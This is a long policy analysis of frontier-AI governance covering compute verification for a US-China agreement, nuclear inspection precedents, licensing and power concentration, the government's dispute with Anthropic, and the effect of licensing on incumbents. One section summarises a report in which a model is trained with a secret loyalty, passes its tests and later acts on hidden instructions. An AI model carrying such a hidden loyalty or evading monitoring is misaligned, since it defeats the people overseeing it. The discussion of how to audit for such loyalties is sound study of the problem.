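| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

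An agreement about testing frontier models before release would mostly depend on regulating computation in data centres. The study's five-year timeline would end in mid-2030, and only if states had started when it was published. The study makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. These assumptions make its conclusion that verification will eventually be possible more credible as a technical judgement. The study adds that AI computation will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

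Monitoring devices outside the AI chips will probably be ready first, perhaps after several months of focused work. Factories could make these devices with older technology, and both countries could inspect them. New features inside the chips would take several years and might need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a country would find it hard to prove that a new feature had no hidden purpose. However, some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result.

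Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect violations by itself.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what a chip does | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | States could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
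| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | States could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready | They depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | They depend on how well people can lie |
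| National intelligence | One state may be able to do it alone | More adversarial, and harder for others to check |

The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified with the hardware layers, but expect that states could get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress. Open problems include proving that a group of chips ran only the declared work and building tamper-proof cases for servers. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, and attempts to break the tools before any state depends on them.

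Using several layers is a sensible way to compensate for the weakness of each. If three layers each caught half of all violations and failed independently, together they would catch 87.5%, enough to deter A even if a head start were worth 10. But the layers are not completely independent, because an employee too frightened to report a violation may also hide it in an interview.

Verification would also be expensive. Countries might have to replace insecure chips, and someone would have to make and install the sensors. Harack and colleagues add that checks may slow AI computations, and that nobody knows how much it would cost to fit monitored network equipment at scale. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could also expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

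*AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise the US government to speed up the development of verification technology. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appeared. This is a good argument for research on verification, since a government can build and test the tools before deciding whether it wants an agreement. The government would still face the political problem of letting a rival use them.

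### Two nuclear precedents

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both enriching uranium outside international inspection, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country examine the other's plants. Each country's own regulator, not ABACC, still licenses its reactors.

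Brazil also showed how a country can accept inspection without revealing everything. It kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. After a dispute in 2004, Brazil and the IAEA agreed to give inspectors a better view of the surrounding pipes and valves, but not of the centrifuges. Inspectors could still check the uranium going in and coming out. A neutral data centre would give Kestrel's weights similar protection, though computation is much harder to measure than uranium.

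ABACC has lasted more than 30 years, but it had unusually good conditions. The two countries were rivals but not enemies. Both had returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites in 1987, four years before the agreement. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a separate four-party agreement, so they never had to rely only on each other. The United States and China would start with much less trust and much more at stake.

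New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, is the closer comparison. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved missiles, and allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. On some visits, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Inspectors made more than 300 visits. The treaty shows that even countries that target each other with nuclear weapons can run a detailed system of checks.

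US and Russian inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's main limits, but the United States could no longer confirm this on site and withheld some of its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

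The inspections failed because relations between the governments collapsed, even though the methods had worked. An AI agreement would face the same risk, and its members might lose more of their ability to check each other. After New START inspections stopped, satellites could still count missile silos and submarines. A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot tell whether the chips inside are testing Kestrel or training its successor. States could rely less on visits by installing devices that keep monitoring between inspections, but a government that wanted to leave the agreement could disconnect them.

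### Internal use and small models

Large training runs are easier to verify than some kinds of deployment. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, usually in a few places, so inspectors know roughly where to look. After training, a single copy of Kestrel may need only a few machines to run. The developer can also change the filters and instructions around a model overnight, so a check before release is weak evidence of the safeguards in place a month later.

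Public release on the developer's own servers is fairly easy to check. Officials in B can open an account, run their tests and compare the answers with those in the approved record. This works only if A allows them to use the model. The June 2026 directive, which barred foreigners from two American models, would have prevented such checks.

Internal use is harder to verify, because outsiders cannot open an account to use the model. For example, Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build its successor, but China could not check from outside whether Anthropic had waited. It would need trustworthy records of which models the company's chips ran and for what purpose, and these would contain some of the company's most valuable research. Resident evaluators might be more practical, since they could confirm the wait without passing on the details.

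Small models are even harder to check, because a developer may be able to train one to reproduce some of Kestrel's abilities and run it on a few ordinary graphics chips, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues would monitor. Harack and colleagues note that exempting less powerful hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement but leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned. They are most pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses, especially weapons, because of technical limits and governments' reluctance to let others inspect them.

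An agreement would therefore work best if it required its main checks while Kestrel is still in a large data centre, before staff use it widely or the developer publishes its weights. This goes further than the usual licence for public release. A and B would also have to agree on rules for internal work, where their companies have the most secrets.

### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington the next day, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

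*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American text, which places the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese one, which places it "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or a shared rule on releasing models. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, with aims that included sharing best practices for testing advanced models.

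Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Trump called minimal safeguards positive, but when a reporter asked what they would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

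It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The two leaders discussed AI, and their governments may count that as the exchange. But AsiaOne's account of what Bessent reported after the trip mentions no separate session of the dialogue and no comparison of tests or incident reports.

The understanding on military decisions would be a difficult place to start verification because it concerns the systems both countries guard most closely. The incident channel is more promising. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the channel's details were still unsettled on the day of the meeting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need rules at home that make large AI companies tell it about serious incidents. The two sides would also have to settle how grave an incident must be before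 one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger.

Such a channel would let each country warn the other, but not check whether the other had reported everything. It could still be useful practice for verification, because officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident and learn to exchange technical evidence without giving away secrets. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

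## Who gains power when permission is required

Reciprocal verification lets country B check whether country A has kept its promises about Kestrel. It does not stop A's government from using its power over Kestrel's developer to help friends or hurt critics. When people warn that authorization centralises power, they may have any of three relationships in mind:

- **An executive and its own developers.** Officials who can delay or refuse a release have leverage over the company that wants it.
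- **A home state and foreign users.** When A withdraws Kestrel, people in B lose it too, and they cannot vote in A.
- **A world body and its member states.** An international authority's decision applies everywhere, including in states that opposed it.

A remedy for one of these problems can leave another unsolved or make it worse. Country A's courts may protect the developer from A's president, but they offer little protection to a hospital in country B. An international body could protect that hospital from A, but it would have power over both countries.

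### Secret criteria and official favour

The fear that an executive will reward allies and punish critics depends on four premises: officials have wide discretion over releases, outsiders cannot tell favouritism from caution, some officials want to abuse the power, and neither courts nor legislators can correct them in time.

In June 2026, the US government held back models from two companies without a licensing statute, which supports the first premise. The secrecy of its review framework supports the second. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for it to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers a month later,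 according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the published order also does not define the "trusted partners" who may use a model before the public, or limit how long they may have exclusive access. The government and a developer could therefore agree to keep a model within a chosen group indefinitely. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether the review covers its model, as Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

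The Center for American Progress imagines how a president could exploit this. He could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor in which his family had invested. He could also secretly demand changes to what a model tells people about politics. The Center offers no evidence that any of this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out under a secret framework.

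### The government's dispute with Anthropic

The best evidence about motive comes from a dispute over military contracts. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

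These facts, and those that follow, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to defence. The formal designation came on 3 March. Its only rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after both announcements, whose author complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March the same author wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

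Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risk allows. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under another law. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the ruling would make a contractor choose between accepting the secretary's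 demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. By that definition, almost any safeguard a developer trains into a model could count as a risk. If Congress writes a licensing law, it should keep the grounds for refusal narrow, because a court can hold officials to narrow grounds much more easily than to broad ones.

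The appeals ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until Anthropic wins, companies that use its models in federal contracts face legal risk despite the victory in California, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

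The dispute is only indirect evidence about authorization, because it concerned what the government buys, and Claude stayed on sale to everyone else. Governments have to be free to choose their suppliers, and two courts disagree about why this one acted. Neither ruling dealt with the June export directive. Still, a judge found on an undisputed record that senior officials had tried to make a public example of an AI company for criticising them. Anyone designing a licence therefore has to assume that officials like these may one day issue it.

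The litigation also supports the premise that a court remedy can come too late. Judge Lin gave judgment six months after the announcements. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the other designation while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court cited an active military conflict and a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company. Six months is longer than most leads in frontier AI, so a developer that won its case against a wrongful refusal might get permission to release a model that customers no longer wanted.

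### Ball's case against a licensing body

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and co-wrote the proposal to regulate firms by their spending, objects to licensing even when officials mean well. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he calls it "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology". A drug regulator decides about medicines, whereas whoever can refuse to license a frontier model has some control over everything it may be used for, including writing software, giving legal advice, teaching children and helping design weapons. Ball doubts that one body could understand such a wide range of risks. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the regulator.

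Supporters of licensing can answer that the authority need not judge everything a model does. A statute could let it refuse Kestrel only because of a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons. That would remove most excuses for policing Kestrel's politics and make the authority's job more manageable. But Ball's objection would still apply, though with less force, because the statute would limit the reasons for a refusal, not who is affected by it. If the authority refused Kestrel because of its knowledge of viruses, accountants and teachers would lose Kestrel too, unless the developer could remove that knowledge or block access to it.

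Ball would have the federal government require transparency about the gravest risks and pay for specialised testing. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models, would check companies' claims about their safeguards. This would spread the work of judging models among several bodies. But Ball wrote soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the directive of 12 June, which showed that the president can block a model without a licensing body. If the government declined to create one, the president would keep that power, with fewer rules about its use.

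### Limits on the licensor

Published thresholds would make favouritism easier to spot. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified American criteria with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model. If everyone knew that a score above 20 on a biological weapons test meant refusal, officials who refused Kestrel despite its score of 12 would have to explain why. RUSI adds that without a common standard, each company must negotiate alone with a government that may also be its customer. A shared standard would make it politically easier for a company to resist the government.

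Deadlines stop officials from punishing a developer by stalling its application. If silence counts as approval, officials have to refuse in writing, and the developer can challenge the refusal in court. A statute could allow one short extension, for stated reasons, to keep an overworked office from approving a dangerous model by default.

Judicial review helps only if it is quick and the judges are willing to question claims about national security. The appeals court's refusal to act in April suggests that a general right to sue is not enough. A licensing law could require a hearing within days, let judges see classified evidence in private, and put the burden of proof on the government.

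Legislative override is difficult in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress would therefore usually need two-thirds of both houses to overrule a president who had blocked a model. Automatic expiry would be a stronger check. For example, an emergency restriction could lapse after 30 days unless Congress renewed it. The president would then need support in Congress to keep a model off the market, though a deadlocked Congress might let a dangerous model return.

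All of these limits work better if the people who test models are independent of those who want a particular result. In November the Associated Press, relying on two unnamed former officials, reported that a White House office had asked CAISI, the federal testing centre since renamed to mention superintelligence, to report to it informally. América TeVé carried the story as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, so it would struggle to contradict either the White House or a large developer.

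Senator Maria Cantwell's outline for a federal law, published on 7 October, would divide the technical work. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the federal standards agency NIST would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models, and independent auditors would check before release that developers had met federal safeguards. An official who wanted to favour one company would have to persuade or overrule several institutions. Developers would face more paperwork and probably more delay.

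### Foreign users and AI sovereignty

Foreigners have a separate complaint about home-state control. A few American companies have a clear lead in frontier AI, so the US government can cut off much of the world from the best models. People abroad cannot vote that government out and may find it hard to challenge a decision to cut them off in court. If their own countries' models are much worse, they have no good replacement.

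The June directive was an unusually blunt use of this power because it sorted users by nationality instead of risk. Under it, a German hospital could not use Fable 5 to check its own software, but an American with no particular reason to have the model could. Foreign governments had no formal part in the decision. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France a few days later, but RUSI writes that they did not discuss the directive.

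Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage from the embargo to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting secretary of commerce. President Obama tried to reassure Americans that the surveillance programme PRISM did not apply to them, which alarmed foreigners. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. The US government later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted. In Kerry's view, the embargo likewise treats allies as adversaries.

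The cut-off also strengthened demands for AI sovereignty, a state's ability to build or use AI without depending on another state's consent. Virkkunen, a European commissioner, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model. According to Kerry, some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026.

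Most of this began before June. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Europeans had complained for years about their dependence on American technology. The cut-off probably did more to help existing projects win support than to start new ones. It certainly strengthened their backers' case, because they could point to an actual loss of access.

Spending on sovereignty will not bring independence soon. An earlier report that Kerry wrote with colleagues at Brookings and another think tank found that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI alone. A British model trained on Nvidia chips would still depend on American export policy. Some governments will settle for models with published weights, often Chinese ones. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers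 in Africa and Latin America. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, though it may not get the next version.

These responses weaken home-state control. Every country that builds a capable developer adds another government whose cooperation an authorization regime needs, and a licensor cannot control users who switch to published weights. A home state that uses its veto carelessly may therefore end up with less control over frontier AI than one that uses it sparingly.

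Foreigners also benefit when a home state stops a dangerous model, as a defender of the directive could reply, because they might be among its victims. A government facing an urgent danger cannot wait for its allies to vote, but it can still restrict users by risk, warn its allies and let their experts test the model. Kerry recommends safety reviews of leading models through the international network of government testers. Companies can also offer foreign customers some protection. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. That promise is useful against a long suspension, but an order that takes effect in 90 minutes would do its damage before a court could review it.

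### Votes in a world body

An international authority would give B a say over Kestrel, but critics fear that the great powers would run it. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a global scheme can hardly work without those two countries, and they can demand special rights in return for joining. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, gives a veto to each of them and to no one else.

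Poorer states have less bargaining power because they have no developers or chips to withhold. Yet they might be harmed by a model that was wrongly approved, or lose the benefits of one that was wrongly refused. Kenya is the only African member of the international testing network. States that help design the tests will probably look first for the dangers that worry them most, and may overlook failures in languages that few of their people speak.

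A mistake by a world body is also hard to escape. If A wrongly refuses Kestrel, B may still be able to get a similar model from another country, but not if a world body has wrongly refused Kestrel and everything like it. A right to withdraw from the agreement would help, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. But A could also use that right to escape a correct refusal of its own developer's model. Letting each state refuse models that the body has approved could reduce the harm from wrongful approvals, but it wouldn't help a state that wants a model the body has refused.

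Who gains power depends largely on the voting rules. Those of Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, are an alternative to equal votes and to the great-power veto in the UN Security Council.

| Voting rule | Who can carry a decision | Who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | A majority of states, however little AI they have | No state alone |
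| Security Council | Nine of 15 members, if no permanent member objects | Any of the five permanent members |
| Intelsat's board after 1973 | At least four members with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three members | A large member with a few allies |

Giving each state one vote is fairest to poorer governments, but the states with the chips could lose every vote and would probably refuse to join on those terms. Making them permanent members with a veto keeps them in, but if a model needs a vote to be approved, each permanent member can keep its rivals' models off the market. If the body instead has to vote to refuse a model, each can protect its own developers.

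At Intelsat, the American member began with about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement of 1973 tied votes to each member's use of the system, capped any member's share at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. Major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three members. Suppose an AI authority copied these rules but weighted votes by computing capacity, of which A had 60%, B had 20% and twenty smaller states had 1% each. The cap would reduce A to 40% of the votes and raise B to about 21% and each smaller state to nearly 2%. A and B could then approve Kestrel with the support of any three smaller states. The twenty smaller states could also outvote A and B, because they would make up all but two of the members. A would need three allies to block a decision.

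This seems the most promising of the three rules, because it gives the leading states a reason to join without giving any of them a veto. But A and B would need to win over only a few smaller states, perhaps by offering them cheap access to chips. Intelsat's members also shared a commercial interest in a working satellite system. A government that lost a vote over its most valuable company, or over a model it wanted for its armed forces, would have a far stronger reason to leave.

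### Power in the hands of companies

Without a public authority, the company that built a frontier model usually decides who gets it. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that all the initial participants were American. Nobody had elected the people who chose them, and banks or hospitals outside the group had no right of appeal. An OpenAI executive, whom Just Security quotes from Politico, said, "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

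The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar argument about war. It filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It thinks a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

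This is a serious argument against relying on companies' good intentions, but it fits the facts of the dispute less well. According to the California order, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, and the two disputed limits were terms in a contract. The department could have bought from another supplier, and Hegseth himself said it had many. The argument would be much stronger if one company were so far ahead that the government had no alternative.

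The voluntary accord of September 2026 leaves most of the checking to the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of December each signatory should hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. A committee of each company's own board will aim to review the company's compliance by 31 January 2027.

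A licence can transfer some of the developers' power to the public, but it limits them only if the licensing authority is prepared to refuse permission. Licensing can also ally the government with the developers. Just Security argues that the June order lets the White House and leading developers manage access together, to the benefit of both.

### Which arrangement limits a single actor

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research organisation Forethought, considers the most extreme form of centralisation. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to go along, and many may refuse. The report describes three ways in which very capable AI could remove that obstacle:

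- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them. The model passes its tests, enters the armed forces and later acts on its hidden instructions.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to overpower everyone else.

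The report recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to frontier systems for several independent groups. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. All of this concerns AI more capable than today's, so nobody can test how likely such a coup is. The reasoning is still useful for comparing authorization regimes, because each can be judged by what its worst possible operator could do with it.

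Requiring a licence for public release does little to stop a leader who wants obedient military AI, because he doesn't need to release it to the public. Limits on government use have to come from other laws, from courts, and sometimes from suppliers that refuse. Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance was one such check, whether or not a company should be the one to exercise it. But the appeals court was worried by the ability to train restrictions into a model, and an insider would need the same ability to give a model a secret loyalty. Blacklisting one company does not address that danger, but independent audits of every supplier might, if auditors learn to detect loyalties that models have been trained to hide.

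Authorization can make exclusive access worse. If officials deny the public access to Kestrel but keep it for their own agencies and a few chosen partners, they create the imbalance that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Even a justified delay gives the insiders a head start. An executive that sets the criteria in secret, gets the model first and chooses who gets it next holds most of the powers that a safe design would separate.

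A single international laboratory such as MAGIC would replace several rival projects, so whoever captured it would face no competitor with similar AI. A world licensor that built no models would be less dangerous, especially if it capped each member's votes. Market-access control adds independent authorities that can object, although they may learn little about models that never go on sale. Reciprocal verification lets foreign inspectors look for abuses that domestic officials would rather hide. Governments will resist these inspections most strongly for military systems, where hidden loyalties would matter most.

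No single design blocks all three routes. The safest combination is probably a domestic licensor that the president cannot easily direct, several competing developers, and testers whom neither the president nor the developers can dismiss. Foreign inspectors could check that officials applied the agreed tests to every developer. When the licensor refuses public release, the law should also restrict what the developer and the government may do with the model, and give Congress and the courts enough access to check compliance. That access would increase the risk of theft, because each additional institution with access to a dangerous model is another place it could be stolen from.

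## Approved developers, approved evaluators and the position of incumbents

Officials who treat every applicant fairly can still end up with fewer developers to regulate. Critics argue that licensing protects incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier, even without political favouritism. The argument has four steps:

1. Approval costs money and time, and much of the cost is the same for every applicant.
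2. A large firm spreads the cost over large sales, which a small firm cannot do.
3. Officials depend on incumbents for expertise, so incumbents help write the requirements and the requirements come to suit them.
4. Fewer firms enter, and the incumbents face less competition.

### How the same cost weighs on different firms

Suppose approval costs each applicant $2 million a year in tests, documents and staff. A firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on approval, probably more than its whole profit, while a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02%. The table also shows a more demanding regime, which costs $50 million.

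| Annual revenue | Approval costs $2 million | Approval costs $50 million | With an exemption below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 20% of revenue | 500% | Pays nothing |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 12.5% | Pays nothing |
| $600 million | 0.3% | 8.3% | Pays in full |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% | Pays in full |

The $500 million figure has become common. Amodei's June proposals use it for AI revenue, and Illinois legislators used it in SB 315, a frontier safety bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

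An exemption protects small firms but can discourage them from growing past the threshold. If approval costs $50 million, a firm that crosses the threshold by growing from $490 million to $510 million in sales gains $20 million in sales but must spend $50 million on compliance. It might limit its growth instead, or sell itself to an incumbent that already has approval. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the requirements. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold based only on training computation will eventually cover firms too small to comply. Adding a financial threshold prevents this, but it can exempt dangerous small developers.

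Approval fees alone would rarely keep a company out of frontier AI, because chips, data centres and researchers already cost so much. If a training run costs $200 million, a $2 million fee adds 1%. The main exception is a challenger that has found a cheap training method. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, so the same fee would have added more than a third to that cost.

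Delay is probably the greater burden. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has no other product to sell uses up $60 million of its investors' money during a six-month review. An incumbent can keep selling its older models while it waits.

### Approving a model and approving a firm

Suppose that approval costs $2 million for each model, or $10 million for a firm and everything it releases that year. If the authority switched from approving models to approving firms, an incumbent with ten models would pay $10 million instead of $20 million, while a newcomer with one model would pay $10 million instead of $2 million.

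The two kinds of approval also require different evidence. If Kestrel's developer is new, it can still show that Kestrel passes a biological weapons test, but it will find it much harder to show a good record of handling incidents or guarding weights, because it has had little time to build one. Ball wants to regulate firms, for reasons like those he and Ramakrishnan gave, but he accepts that this makes preventing capture by those firms a crucial problem.

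A closed list restricts entry even more than an open system, in which any firm that meets published criteria becomes an approved developer. If the state names five firms and sets no procedure for adding a sixth, Kestrel's developer could match the five on every test and still have no right to join them. Officials would probably ask the five about the newcomer's security, because those firms know most about the subject, but all five would have a commercial reason to find fault. Investors would see the risk and might encourage the founders to sell to one of the five. An authority can avoid some of these problems by letting a newcomer train models under close supervision and build the record it needs.

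### Open weights and early partners

Developers that publish their weights cannot monitor how people use their models, and users can often remove the safeguards with little computation. If approval requires monitoring or lasting safeguards, these developers cannot qualify, however careful they are. A financial threshold would exempt many of them but almost certainly not Meta.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to treat people who modify published models. If every modified version needs approval, a university that retrains a model to study it must apply just as a company would. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act more sensibly place a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

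Caputo and colleagues suggested that Britain offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification, to bring them into the system without excessive cost. Developers would not have to pay for evaluation, but they could still be refused authorization, sometimes rightly. Published weights cannot be recalled, so an authority may have good grounds to allow Kestrel to run on its developer's servers but forbid publication of its weights. This would reduce competition, but it would be justified if the danger were real. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change.

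Early access to a model can give an AI company's customers an advantage over their rivals. Suppose a large security firm gets Kestrel 60 days before a small competitor. It can find weaknesses in its clients' software that the competitor misses, and clients who switch to it may never go back. Under the American order of June 2026, the developer and the government choose the "trusted partners" together, and both will tend to choose firms they already know. A published application procedure with some places reserved for small firms would help, but the list has to stay limited because each extra partner makes a leak more likely.

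### What happened to web vendors after the GDPR

Europe's privacy law offers unusually good data on how regulation affects concentration. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied vendors that supply websites with tools such as advertising, audience measurement and hosting. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

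In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May 2018, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. Vendor use and concentration both returned to their earlier levels by the end of the year. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% above its old level in December.

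The small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have expected large vendors to offer a better product or a lower legal risk. Exempting AI developers below a size threshold would not prevent this. A bank might avoid a small developer because it is exempt from approval, and buy from an approved one instead. Approval could also help a newcomer, since the bank would know that an unfamiliar model had met the same standard as the well-known ones.

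The study provides stronger evidence about the first week than about the longer term. Vendor use had been growing for years and the study had no clean control group, so part of the recovery may be a continuation of that growth. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less careful about compliance once they noticed. A licensing authority that enforced its rules from the start might have a more lasting effect. But the GDPR doesn't require vendors to get permission, so the study is only indirect evidence of what a licence would do.

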